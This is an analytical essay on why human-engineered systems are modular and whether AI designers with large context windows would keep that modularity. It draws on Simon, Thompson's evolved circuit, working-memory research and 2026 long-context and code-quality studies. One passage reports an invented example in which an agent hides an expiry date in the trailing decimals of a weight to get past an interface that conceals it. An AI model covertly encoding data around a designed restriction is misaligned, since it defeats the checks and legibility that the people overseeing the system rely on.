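# Why human-engineered systems are modular, and whether AI designers face the same pressure

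## Modules, nearly independent parts and the argument to be tested

A system is modular if people can build, understand and change its parts one at a time. Most large things that engineers make are modular to some degree. A mechanic can replace a car's battery without thinking about the gearbox, and a programmer can rewrite the code that prints a shop's invoices without reading the code that stores its passwords. One of several explanations is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once, so they build in pieces small enough to think about. AI systems now write a good deal of software, and they can take in far more text at once than a person can. If human memory were the only reason for modular design, AI designs might stop being modular, and people might become unable to follow them.

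For example, suppose a circuit has to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. An engineer might use a clock that ticks a million times a second, a counter that counts the ticks in one cycle of the tone, and a comparator that checks the count against a threshold. One cycle of the slow tone lasts 1,000 ticks and one cycle of the fast tone lasts 100, so a threshold of 300 separates them. Each part has a job that can be described in a sentence. To distinguish other tones, the engineer only has to change the threshold.

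Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, did the same job without a clock. He used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, to configure 100 of the logic cells on a chip that software can rewire. The algorithm tested 50 random configurations on the physical chip, bred the next 50 mostly from the better ones, and continued for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. The final circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts as the tone changed. Many people had thought this impossible, because each cell responds in a few nanoseconds and a cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond.

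Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed by freezing cells at constant values and keeping them frozen wherever performance held up. This left 32 cells unfrozen. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet freezing one of them severely degraded the circuit. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not determine which. When he loaded the configuration into another region of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7 per cent. No cell or group of cells stands out as the timer, and on Thompson's account the only time reference is the natural dynamics of the components. An evolutionary search produced this circuit, so it is evidence that such designs can work, but only weak evidence about what an AI designer would choose.

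A module is a part of a system whose elements interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest. The counter is a module. Its interface is everything a designer must know about it to connect other parts to it: which wire brings in the ticks, when the count restarts, and which wires carry the result. In Thompson's circuit, the equivalent list would have to include the chip's temperature and the position of the cells on the silicon, because both affect the behaviour. Coupling is the degree to which a change in one part forces changes in others. Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2014), in *Hidden Structure*, illustrate it with a car: the choice between a combustion engine and electric drive affects many later decisions, while the choice of leather seats affects almost none. An integral design, the opposite of a modular one, spreads its functions across its parts, so nobody can alter one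 part alone.

### Heat in a building

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, gave the classic explanation of why weak links between parts make a system easier to think about. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and partitions that hold back little heat divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building is at almost one temperature.

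Simon called a system like this nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run they affect it only in aggregate. Once the temperature within a room has evened out, one thermometer is enough for that room, and separate readings from its cubicles add nothing to a forecast for the building.

The smallest case has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Let heat pass between the two cubicles of a room with strength 1, and between any cubicle in A and any cubicle in B with strength 0.01. The temperature of A's first cubicle then obeys

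$$\frac{da_1}{dt} = (a_2 - a_1) + 0.01\,(b_1 - a_1) + 0.01\,(b_2 - a_1)$$

and the other three follow the same pattern. Subtracting the equation for $a_2$ from the one for $a_1$ makes the B terms cancel, apart from what they add to the rate:

$$\frac{d(a_1 - a_2)}{dt} = -2.02\,(a_1 - a_2)$$

Averaging over each room makes the strong links cancel instead, and leaves

$$\frac{d(\bar a - \bar b)}{dt} = -0.04\,(\bar a - \bar b)$$

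Differences inside a room therefore die away about 50 times faster than differences between rooms. If A's cubicles start at 30 and 20 degrees and B's at 16 and 14, then by time 2 A's cubicles are within 0.2 degrees of each other, while the gap between the room averages has only shrunk from 10 degrees to 9.2. That gap doesn't fall to 0.2 until about time 100. From time 2 onwards, someone forecasting room B's temperature needs to know only room A's average.

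The advantage depends on how weak the cross-links are. With a cross-link strength of $\varepsilon$, the two rates are $2 + 2\varepsilon$ and $4\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ they are 3 and 2, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ they are equal, so one can no longer treat the rooms separately for any period. Simon and Albert Ando proved the general result in 1961. As *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* (2020) restates it, for any error one will tolerate, sufficiently weak cross-links keep the approximation within that error. How weak they must be can depend on the internal details of every block, so there is no universal threshold below which a system counts as nearly decomposable.

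Real systems may also not meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem covers linear systems, in which a weak link has a proportionately weak effect. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, called Simon's hope a little optimistic, because the links that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. Thompson's circuit supports Cilliers's view, because it depended on stray coupling between neighbouring cells, which digital designers leave out of their models. *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems* (2015) extends the analysis to nonlinear systems, with explicit error bounds, but notes that in biology and neuroscience the gap between fast and slow timescales can be quite small.

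### Three measures of structure

A design structure matrix is a table that lists a system's parts down the side and again along the top, with a mark wherever the row's part depends on the column's part. The one below describes an invoicing program of four files. The invoice file uses the totals file, which uses the prices file, which uses a file of exchange rates.

| | Invoice | Totals | Prices | Rates |
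|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invoice** | itself | direct | indirect | indirect |
| **Totals** | | itself | direct | indirect |
| **Prices** | | | itself | direct |
| **Rates** | | | | itself |

Propagation cost is the share of the system that a change to a randomly chosen part can reach. *A Longitudinal Study of Identifying and Paying Down Architectural Debt* (2018) describes a calculation that starts from the direct dependencies and adds indirect ones until none are left. The propagation cost is then the share of filled cells, which here is 10 out of 16, or 62.5 per cent, if each file counts as reaching itself. A change to the exchange rates can reach all four files, while a change to the invoice reaches only the invoice. If a programmer adds a line that makes the exchange-rate file look up the customer's country in the invoice file, the dependencies form a loop, every file depends on every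 other, and the propagation cost rises to 100 per cent. The figure is an upper bound, since many changes stop at the first interface they meet.

Loops of this kind are common in real software. Baldwin and colleagues examined 1,286 releases of 17 applications and found that most had one dominant group of files, each depending directly or indirectly on all the others. In an early version of the Mozilla browser suite, that group held 33 per cent of the files. The group, the files that depended on it and the files it depended on made up 73 per cent of the system. Tracing indirect links also showed that a large commercial program had a very different structure from Mozilla's, although the two had similar scores on a standard coupling measure (4.86 against Mozilla's 5.39). The files in the dominant group were often scattered across several nominal modules, so a tidy set of folders is poor evidence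 of modularity.

The modularity score, Q, works on any network once someone has divided it into groups. It is the share of links that fall inside the groups, minus the share one would expect by chance:

$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $m$ is the total number of links, $L_c$ the number inside group $c$, and $d_c$ the number of link-ends attached to members of group $c$. The second term is a square because, if link-ends paired up at random, a group with half of them would contain about a quarter of the links. With weighted links, $m$, $L_c$ and $d_c$ are sums of strengths. The two rooms above then score 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two equal groups. Raising the cross-links to strength 1 lowers the score to −0.17.

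Q and propagation cost can give very different results for the same system. For example, a program might have ten groups of five files, with the groups joined in a ring by single one-way links. Within each group, every pair of files is linked, and the links include a loop through all five files. Q is about 0.8, which looks very modular, but propagation cost is 100 per cent. Q in this form ignores the direction of links and does not follow chains of them. Baldwin and colleagues make much the same complaint about methods from social network analysis. A claim that an AI-written program is "less modular" means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

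### Legibility

Legibility is how easily a given reader, human or AI, can work out what a system does and predict the effect of a change. The definition includes the reader because a program that is legible to one programmer may be illegible to a colleague who has never learned the language it is written in.

Modularity makes a system easier to understand because, as Simon argued, if parts affect each other only in aggregate, a reader can ignore the inside of every part except the one at hand. He added that complex systems that lack this structure might largely escape our understanding, because analysing them would exceed our memory or our ability to compute. He left open whether people understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it looks hierarchical because people fail to notice the parts that aren't.

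Still, a system can have either property without the other. A stone arch is integral, since removing almost any stone brings it down, yet a child can see how it stands. Conversely, replacing every name in a well-organised program with a random string leaves the dependencies between files unchanged, so the matrix, the propagation cost and Q stay the same, but the program becomes much harder for a human to maintain. It would probably become harder for an AI to understand too, though perhaps not by the same amount.

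### The argument

With the terms in place, the worry about AI designers can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineered things are legible to people because they are modular.
2. They are modular because their designers have small working memories.
3. AI designers have much larger working memories.
4. So AI designs will lose their modularity, and with it their legibility to people.

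Working memory here means the information a designer can use at one moment without looking it up again. In *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, a position paper on software engineering, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) defend something close to this argument, but they recommend the change that the argument predicts. They claim that modularity and related principles exist chiefly to protect human memory, and that imposing them on a language model only hides information from it. In one of their examples, an agent needs a food item's expiry date, but the interface hides it, so the agent encodes the date in the trailing decimals of the item's weight. All their examples are invented, and they report no measurements.

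Each step of the argument can fail while the others hold. Legibility might depend as much on good names, documentation and familiar conventions as on modules, as the program with scrambled names suggests. In that case AI designs could become unreadable while staying modular, or become integral and remain readable to people with good explanations of them.

The argument depends most on the claim that limited memory causes modularity. Memory has to be the only thing pushing designers towards modules, or at least the only one strong enough, because otherwise removing the limit changes little. Simon's own explanation of why complex systems are built from stable parts, a parable of two watchmakers, relies on interruptions and does not mention memory. Even Wang and colleagues grant that modularity also controls dependencies, makes verification possible and lets components evolve independently, and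 none of these is obviously a response to human weakness.

The premise about AI memory looks safest, but it needs qualifying. A language model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). However, a model that accepts a text can't necessarily use all of it, and Wang and colleagues themselves say that context can "rot". They also stress that a model keeps no lasting memory of its own once the window resets. *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution* (Callebaut, 2007) quotes Simon's remark that the mind's capacity is very small compared with the size of the problems it faces. Because that remark concerns capacity relative to problem size, a designer with a thousand times the memory who takes on systems a thousand times larger is as limited as the human designer was.

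Finally, the conclusion could fail even if all three premises were true, because removing a reason for modules does not supply a reason against them. Something would also have to favour integral designs. One candidate is efficiency. Thompson's circuit did its job with 32 cells and no clock, and he thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need significantly more silicon. The other candidate is the rarity of modular designs. Simon pointed out that nearly decomposable systems are a vanishingly small fraction of all conceivable ones, so a search with no preference for modules will mostly find designs without them. Thompson was not surprised that his circuit lacked modularity, since nothing in his encoding favoured it. How far this applies to AI designers depends on whether they search as blindly as his algorithm did, and a language model that has learned from human code presumably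 does not.

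## Limited human working memory as a cause of modular design

If small working memories lead designers to build in modules, it matters how small those memories are. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller noted that people can sort simple stimuli into about six or seven categories and can immediately repeat back about as many items. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024), Miller only asked whether the match was more than a coincidence. He counted items in chunks, groups of elements that a person remembers as one unit. The string 149217761945 is twelve chunks to someone who sees digits and three to someone who sees the years 1492, 1776 and 1945.

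Nelson Cowan, in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), argued that Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and that the real limit is three to five chunks. Much of the evidence comes from a task in which a participant briefly sees $N$ coloured squares, then sees the array again and judges whether one marked square has changed colour. Someone who can hold $k$ squares answers correctly if the marked square is one of them, and otherwise guesses. The chance of a correct answer is therefore

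$$p = \frac{k}{N} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)$$

which gives $k = N(2p - 1)$. A person who sees eight squares and is right 75 per cent of the time is holding four.

Other researchers, using other tasks, get estimates between five and seven. Morra and colleagues compared the squares task with one in which people press a learned key for each feature they spot in a figure. Their estimates were about one unit higher for the second task. They concluded that both tasks measure the same capacity, and that the procedure of the squares task uses one unit of it. The dispute matters little to a designer, since almost anything worth engineering has more than seven parts.

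Working memory may be limited more in how many connections it can hold than in how many things. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember lists of words. They made more errors on longer lists, but mostly by confusing one word on the list with another, and they rarely chose a word that wasn't on it. Cowan (2022), in *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory*, reanalysed the data and found a limit on the words as well, at least when the same words were reused across trials. If Oberauer's result carries over from word lists to machines, the limit would be a problem for designers, whose difficulty is usually in tracking which part affects which.

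### From a few chunks to modules

A system of $n$ parts has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that might interact, so four parts have 6 pairs and 64 parts have 2,016. A designer who can hold only four things in mind at once can't think about all 64 parts together, but can put them into sixteen groups of four, put those groups into four larger groups, and treat the four larger groups as the whole system. Each step then involves four things and six pairs. This works only if each group interacts with the others as a single unit, which is Simon's near-decomposability. A designer with limited working memory therefore has a reason to build systems with this property.

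Grouping also reduces the total work. There are 21 groups in all (sixteen, four and one), so the designer checks 126 pairs instead of 2,016. With groups of size $k$ at every level, the total is

$$\frac{k(n-1)}{2}$$

which grows in proportion to the number of parts and not to its square.

Grouping parts reduces both the total number of checks and how much the designer must hold in mind at once, but only the second reduction concerns memory. Someone who could see all 64 parts at once would still have 2,016 pairs to check in a design without groups. Larger groups also require more checks in total. Groups of eight require 252, twice as many as groups of four. So a designer with a huge memory would still have a reason to group parts, as long as checking a pair takes time or effort. This calculation leaves out the effort of finding a good grouping, any performance lost by forbidding links across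 groups, and interactions among three or more parts.

### What Simon and Dijkstra argued

The memory explanation often rests on Simon's idea of bounded rationality, although he meant it as an account of how people make decisions. Callebaut describes it as covering limits on people's knowledge of consequences and on their ability to calculate and to weigh conflicting goals. A person who can't compare every option "satisfices" by setting a standard and choosing the first option that meets it. Simon compared the mind and its task to the two blades of a pair of scissors, because behaviour depends on both. On this view, the same mind should design differently for different kinds of problems.

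Bounded rationality isn't specific to humans, and a larger memory raises the limit without removing it. Callebaut cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who held that in most natural situations finding the best option is intractable for machines as well as brains.

The other classic source is *The Humble Programmer*, a 1972 lecture by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. He said that the competent programmer is aware of "the strictly limited size of his own skull". He was arguing against clever tricks, and complained about a programming language whose users wrote one-line programs and challenged each other to guess what they did. He argued for modular structure separately, proposing that people can satisfactorily solve only problems with "a nicely factored solution". He called this an article of faith and admitted that experimental evidence for it was hard to collect.

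Dijkstra also rejected a supposed law that the effort of programming grows with the square of a program's length. He thought that with good abstractions, the effort need not grow faster than the length. The count of pairs above is consistent with this, provided the program divides into groups that interact weakly.

### Do modules help people understand programs?

In *The Effect of Modularization and Comments on Program Comprehension*, Woodfield, Dunsmore and Shen (1981) wrote one program in eight versions and gave them to 48 experienced programmers, who then answered a 20-question quiz. The program was written as a single block, as functional modules, as a type called "super", or as abstract data types, each with and without comments. An abstract data type bundles data with the operations that may touch it, so the rest of the program does not depend on how the data is stored. Programmers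 given the abstract data type version did significantly better than those given any other, and comments also helped. Because this version also beat the other two modular ones, the result does not show that dividing a program into modules helps in general. The groups were also small, with only six programmers per version if they were spread evenly.

Da Costa, Gheyi and colleagues (2026), in *Refactoring for Novices in Java*, tracked the eye movements of 32 novices as they worked out what eight very short programs would print. Each program had two versions, one with all the logic in a single block and one with part of it moved into a separate method, a named piece of code that the main program calls. The table shows the median seconds readers spent on the lines that differed between versions, with programs sorted from shortest to longest single-block time.

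| Program | Single block | Separate method | Change | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a square | 2.5 | 6.9 | +167% | yes |
| Check if a number is even | 4.7 | 9.8 | +108% | yes |
| Sum of numbers | 8.8 | 21.6 | +146% | yes |
| Count multiples of three | 24.6 | 37.5 | +52% | no |
| Number of digits | 34.5 | 26.0 | −25% | no |
| Factorial | 62.2 | 13.1 | −79% | yes |
| Highest grade | 77.7 | 23.7 | −70% | yes |
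| Next prime | 121.2 | 53.9 | −56% | no |

Over all eight programs, the separate method saved 13 per cent of the time, which was not significant (p = 0.24). But it slowed readers on the four programs that were quickest as a single block and sped them up on the four that were slowest. The effect was nearly complete for the area of a square, with a Cliff's delta of 0.93. This measure compares every reader of one version with every reader of the other and runs from −1 to 1. The eye movements were consistent with the times. The median number of backward jumps fell from 52 to 8 on the factorial program, but rose from 6 to 12.5 on the sum of numbers as readers went back and forth between the call and the method.

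This is roughly what one would expect if a boundary helps only when the logic behind it is too much to hold in mind at once. Some of the pattern is probably chance. With 16 readers per version, a program whose single-block readers happened to be slow would both rank lower in the table and seem to gain more from the separate method. The gain may also have come from the method's name and not from the boundary, since a reader can tell from a name like "calculateFactorial" what the program prints.

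Names can help readers understand code without any change to its structure. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (Neumüller, Raschke and Tichy, 2025) reports an experiment with 56 participants, some of whom received code with labels that named its algorithms and added a little information. The labels raised the median comprehension score by 6 points, or about 23 per cent (p = 0.040), but did not significantly change the time people took (p = 0.991). Such a label lets a reader hold a stretch of code in memory as one chunk, even if that code is not a separate module.

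Experiments on short programs also probably understate the benefit of modules, which ought to matter most when nobody can read everything. The programs in the *Magical Number* experiments and the Java programs all fit on one screen. In *Comprehension of 'Large' Programs in the Context of a Program Maintenance Task* (1987), experienced computer scientists thought aloud while they added features to a telephone switching system of about 9,000 lines, and their strategies differed somewhat from those in studies of much smaller programs. In *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension* (1991), Koenemann and Robertson watched experts modify a complex Pascal program and found that the experts studied only the parts they thought relevant to the change. This is safe only if the unread parts don't affect the change, which is what modules are meant to guarantee.

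### Testing the predictions

If memory determines module size, people with similar memories should make modules of similar size. Braver and Feitelson (2022), in *How Developers Extract Functions*, came close to testing this. They took a file from Requests, a Python library for sending web requests, merged its functions into one block of 208 lines, and asked developers to split it up again. The 23 who returned code each created between 3 and 10 functions and moved between 37 and 95 per cent of the code into them. They tended to split the code where it already had a visible unit, such as an "if" block.

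Expert advice on procedure size varies even more. Braver and Feitelson cite a study of Cobol maintenance that put the best size at 44 statements, and a book on restructuring code that sets a limit of five lines. Size may be the wrong thing to look at. *Criteria for software modularization* analyzed 453 Fortran modules written by professional programmers and found that a module's strength, meaning how far its contents serve one purpose, was a good guide to its fault rate. It also found that arbitrary limits on size made programmers less productive.

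A defender of the memory explanation can fairly reply that memory limits how many chunks a designer can hold, not how many lines, and that an expert's chunk might be twenty lines long. But this makes the prediction very hard to test, because a researcher would have to count a designer's chunks independently of the modules the designer produced.

The explanation also implies that better tools should allow larger modules, since a tool that keeps track of details for the designer frees up working memory. I know of no direct measurement of this, but the history gives it little support. Dijkstra described how computers had become more than a thousand times more powerful, and how people's ambitions for them had grown in proportion. He expected that better programming tools would likewise lead programmers to take on problems that had been beyond them, so the extra capacity would go into larger systems.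 Advice on module size has not moved upwards either. Braver and Feitelson cite a survey in which practitioners widely accepted the recommendation to keep functions very short. One possible reason is that an editor that jumps straight to a function's definition makes it easier to move between functions.

Finally, fields that employ the same kind of minds differ in how modular their designs are, which counts against limited memory as the only cause of modularity, though it can still be one of several. Mechanical products tend to be less modular than digital ones, in large part because of physics. Software also varies widely. When Baldwin and colleagues traced indirect links, they found that a large commercial program had a very different structure from Mozilla's. Simon's scissors metaphor easily accounts for these differences, because the mind's limits are one blade and the task is the other.

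### Chunks, notation and diagrams

One objection is that engineers don't design bridges or operating systems entirely in their heads. They write things down, draw diagrams and recognise familiar patterns, which lets them handle more than they could with working memory alone. In the squares task, Morra and colleagues got higher estimates when people saw the squares for five seconds instead of about a tenth of a second, which they attributed to recoding or chunking. Simon suggested treating long-term memory as part of the environment that the mind works in. If such aids are good enough, a designer could manage thousands of interacting parts on paper without modules.

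Writing a design down only partly makes up for limited working memory, because checking the interactions still takes time. An engineer with a complete chart of 64 interacting parts can look up any pair, but there are 2,016 pairs to check. A diagram reduces this work only if it leaves out most of the parts, and it is then reliable only if the missing parts don't matter to the question at hand.

Chunking also depends on structure. "The counter" is a good chunk for the engineer who built the tone detector, because its interface is enough to predict what it will do. Naming eight cells of Thompson's evolved circuit would not help in the same way, since the engineer would still have to know about the neighbouring cells and the chip's temperature. Familiarity can make up for some of this, as the algorithm labels did. In an unfamiliar system, though, a person can treat a group of parts as a unit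 only if the group behaves as one.

### How much of modularity this explains

Most of the experiments test people reading finished programs, but the explanation is about people designing them. Braver and Feitelson did study people choosing boundaries. Those people followed the visible shape of the code, which might reflect what they could hold in mind or might just be habit. Taste also plays a part. Da Costa and colleagues surveyed 58 other novices, many of whom preferred the separate methods as more readable, but these preferences did not always match how the novices in the experiment performed.

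The evidence supports the claim that people need some grouping in any system with more than a handful of interacting parts if they are to change it by reasoning about it. There is much less evidence about where the boundaries should go or how strict they should be, and those choices account for most of the difference in modularity between programs. Limited working memory seems to explain why large human designs are always at least partly modular, but it does little to explain how modular they are.

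## How much AI systems can keep in view while they design

Limited working memory gives people a reason to build in groups of parts. Whether AI designers share that reason depends on how much a language model can use at once. Its closest equivalent to working memory is its context, the text it receives at each step plus what it has written so far. A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits, runs and tests code over many steps with little human help. Its context holds the task, the files it has opened, the output of the commands it has run and its earlier reasoning. The model can also draw on what it learned in training, but it can't use a file it hasn't opened.

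The context window limits how much code a model can keep in view. Code takes up roughly ten tokens a line. Wirdemann, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation*, counted the tokens in some 24,600 short programs. Dividing their median token counts by their median line counts gives 9 to 14 tokens a line, depending on the language and the quality of the code. A window of a million tokens therefore holds about 100,000 lines. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, list the windows of several models in use in 2026, and the last column of the table below converts them into lines of code.

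| Model | Context window (tokens) | Lines of code, at ten tokens a line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 1,050,000 | 105,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| GLM 5.2 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 262,000 | 26,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 256,000 | 26,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 20,000 |

Later Claude models accept longer inputs than Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), a set of long-context tests from Princeton and the trading firm Jane Street, gave Claude Opus 4.8 inputs of 512,000 tokens, about 80% of the length of *The Lord of the Rings*.

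Many real programs don't fit even in the largest of these windows. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) chose six working programs for an experiment in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, and three of them had more than 100,000 lines, not counting comments. The Linux kernel has tens of millions. Code also has to share the window with instructions, test results and reasoning. An agent that loaded 90,000 lines into a window of a million tokens would have only about 100,000 tokens left for everything else.

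### Finding one fact and combining several

In the traditional test of how much of its context window a model can use, the model has to retrieve a fact from one sentence hidden in a long body of unrelated essays. Strong models have nearly mastered such tests, and Yen and colleagues found that this holds even at 512,000 tokens. But design decisions seldom depend on one fact. A programmer who wants to store prices in cents instead of euros has to find every place in the code that reads a price and work out what each of them does with it.

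Models do worse at combining facts than at finding them. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports tests of 11 models on questions about documents, with inputs of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. The average score fell by 23.9 percentage points between the shortest inputs and the longest. Scores fell most on questions that required combining facts from several documents, where Qwen3 Coder 480B dropped from 93 per cent to 61. Llama 3.1 405B scored 58 per cent overall at 128,000 tokens, while Qwen3 4B, about a hundredth of its size, scored 79 per cent at 32,000. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better at the same lengths.

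Newer models also fail once the questions get hard enough. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tests GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and several others on texts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Many of them do well on the easiest versions of the tasks, but performance "uniformly crashes" as the difficulty increases. The artificial texts were all 128,000 tokens long, so the drop on those came from harder questions, not longer texts.

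Losses can also begin at much shorter lengths. *General Decision Models* (2026) compares two general language models with Jev, which can give only a restricted set of outputs. On one collection of questions, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5 per cent for inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5 per cent for inputs of around 20,000 tokens, the equivalent of 2,000 lines of code. The long inputs came with different questions from the short ones, which may explain some of the fall. In a second test, each answer depended on one sentence in the text. All three models were least accurate when that sentence was near the middle, where Jev was right 80.4 per cent of the time.

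### Keeping track of changes

Working memory in people involves updating information as well as holding it, and psychologists often test this by having someone follow several items as they change. The cup-swapping task in *LEAPS* is similar. There are a hundred tables, each with three balls hidden under five cups. The model reads a long series of swaps, each between two cups on the same table, and must then give the final positions of the three balls on a single table. The amount to remember never grows, because the swaps only move the 300 balls. Yen and colleagues note that people can often do this perfectly with pen and paper.

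At 512,000 tokens, frontier models such as GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 often did no better than naive guessing, and sometimes did worse, on this task and two similar ones involving piles of coins and outstanding orders on a stock exchange. For the cups, the naive guess is random and puts each ball in the right place one time in five. The researchers tested smaller models at several lengths. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, these models' recall stayed fairly steady, while their scores on the new tasks fell by as much as 80 per cent.

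Much of the difficulty comes from the order of events. In the coins task, most operations add a coin to a pile or remove one, and a model can total these in any order. When the share of swaps between piles rose from 10 per cent to 90, scores at the shorter lengths fell by up to half. Swaps have to be followed in sequence, and one missed swap can make everything after it wrong. Order often matters in programs too, because the value of a variable depends on which instruction changed it last. Another task in the set uses real code: the model is given some files and a series of edits, and must write out a few lines as they stand at the end.

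Scores sometimes rose when the models' reasoning limit increased from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, but they levelled off after that. Several models tried to write out every swap and ran out of tokens before they reached an answer.

These results probably understate what a coding agent can do, because the researchers told the models not to rely on code. An agent allowed to write a program could solve the cups task in a dozen lines. The test was more like asking a person to follow the cups without pen and paper, although the models did have thousands of tokens of scratch space. The researchers gave each frontier model only 50 questions per task, so small differences between those models mean little.

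### What a long context costs

Even a model that could use its whole context window would have reasons not to fill it. Most language models produce each new token by comparing it with every token already in the context, so the work per token grows in proportion to the context's length. They also store a record of every earlier token, which takes up memory on the chip and reduces the number of requests one machine can handle at once. Belcak and colleagues measured the combined effect on rented hardware. Generating a token with a 256,000-token window cost 3.6 times as much as with a 16,000-token one for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. On a small local machine, several models took about twice as long per token at the longest contexts. Users rarely notice the difference because providers tend to quote one price per token whatever the length of the input.

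Agents face a further cost because they normally send the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds $a$ tokens, then over $T$ steps the model reads

$$a(1 + 2 + \dots + T) = \frac{a\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total, which grows with the square of the number of steps. An agent that takes 100 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each one ends with a context of 200,000 tokens, but it has read 10.1 million. Trivedi and Schmitt cite an average of about 4 million tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and most of those tokens are input. Providers usually charge less for text that the model has just processed, but they still charge something.

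The agent can avoid most of this by stopping every ten steps, writing a 2,000-token summary and starting again from it. It then reads about 1.3 million tokens instead of 10.1 million, provided it doesn't have to repeat any work. Belcak and colleagues tested this method with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on six sets of tasks that take many steps, limiting the context to between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Accuracy stayed within 6 percentage points of the models' accuracy with their full history, sometimes above it and sometimes below. For each model, it fell by more than 2 points in at most 5 of the 22 settings. They estimated that the shorter contexts made the work between 2.2 and 8.8 times cheaper.

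They then made the model start afresh after every action, carrying over only its summary. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70.2 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks this way, compared with 70.0 per cent with its full history, and GPT 5.6 Sol solved 82.4 per cent, compared with 84.4. In a typical task the context stayed below about 8,000 tokens, less than a thousand lines of code. On tasks with long documents, GPT 5.6 Sol scored between 1 and 31 points higher when it searched the documents with ordinary file commands than when it received everything at once.

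The success of short contexts is partly evidence that agents benefit from the modular structure people have left behind, so it doesn't show that agents with small memories can do without modules. Working from a short context succeeds only if the part of the program that matters to a task is small and the agent can find it. The SWE-bench tasks come from popular repositories that people had already divided into files and modules, and the models may have seen much of that code in training. In Thompson's evolved circuit, by contrast, a designer tracing the connections would have missed some of the cells that mattered. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that a summary can lose something the agent needs later, and they suggest keeping a full record that it can search, which helps if the agent knows what to look for.

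### Does well-structured code help the models that read it?

If modular code makes up for limited memory, models should do better with it, but in 2024 the evidence was against this. Kang, Seo and Kim (2024), in *Revisiting the Impact of Pursuing Modularity for Code Generation*, gave models two worked examples before asking them to solve a programming problem. In their most careful comparison, GPT-3.5 rewrote the examples as separate functions, and people then merged the functions back into one block, so the two versions differed in little but modularity. On one set of problems, the modular examples worked slightly better. DeepSeekCoder 6.7B solved 13.5 per cent of problems on a single attempt with them and 12.6 per cent with the merged ones. On the other set, the merged examples worked better for four of the five models, though in two cases by less than 0.2 points.

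Across 100 examples, Kang and colleagues also found weak negative correlations between how modular an example was and how well a model did after seeing it. They suggested that models had no preference because they had seen both modular and non-modular code in training. The models were small by current standards, and the problems were short contest puzzles. The experiment tested whether models write better code after seeing modular examples, not whether they can understand and change a modular program more easily.

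Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) came closer to the second question in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*. The study is by Lund University and CodeScene, which sells the quality measure the study uses, CodeHealth, and so gains if it predicts how well AI tools work. CodeHealth scores a file from 1 to 10, with lower scores for files that show signs of being hard for people to follow, such as deeply nested logic. The researchers took 5,000 Python files of 60 to 120 lines, half of them scoring 9 or more, and asked models to tidy each file without changing what it did. The table shows how often the files still passed their tests afterwards.

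| Model | Files scoring 9 or more | Files scoring below 9 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 96.2% | 94.8% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 84.0% | no |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 80.7% | 72.2% | yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.1% | 53.0% | yes |
| GLM-4-32B | 60.1% | 50.0% | yes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.7% | 40.6% | yes |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 46.5% | 37.2% | yes |

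The five medium-sized models broke healthy files less often than unhealthy ones, by 9 to 15 percentage points. The difference was much smaller for the two strongest systems, which might mean that better models stop needing tidy code. However, the researchers tested those two on only 1,000 files, and Sonnet's result is compatible with an advantage of up to 7 points for healthy files. The study can't show that poor structure caused the failures, since harder problems might lead to both messier code and more mistakes. Context window size can't explain the differences, because all the files would fit easily into any model's window.

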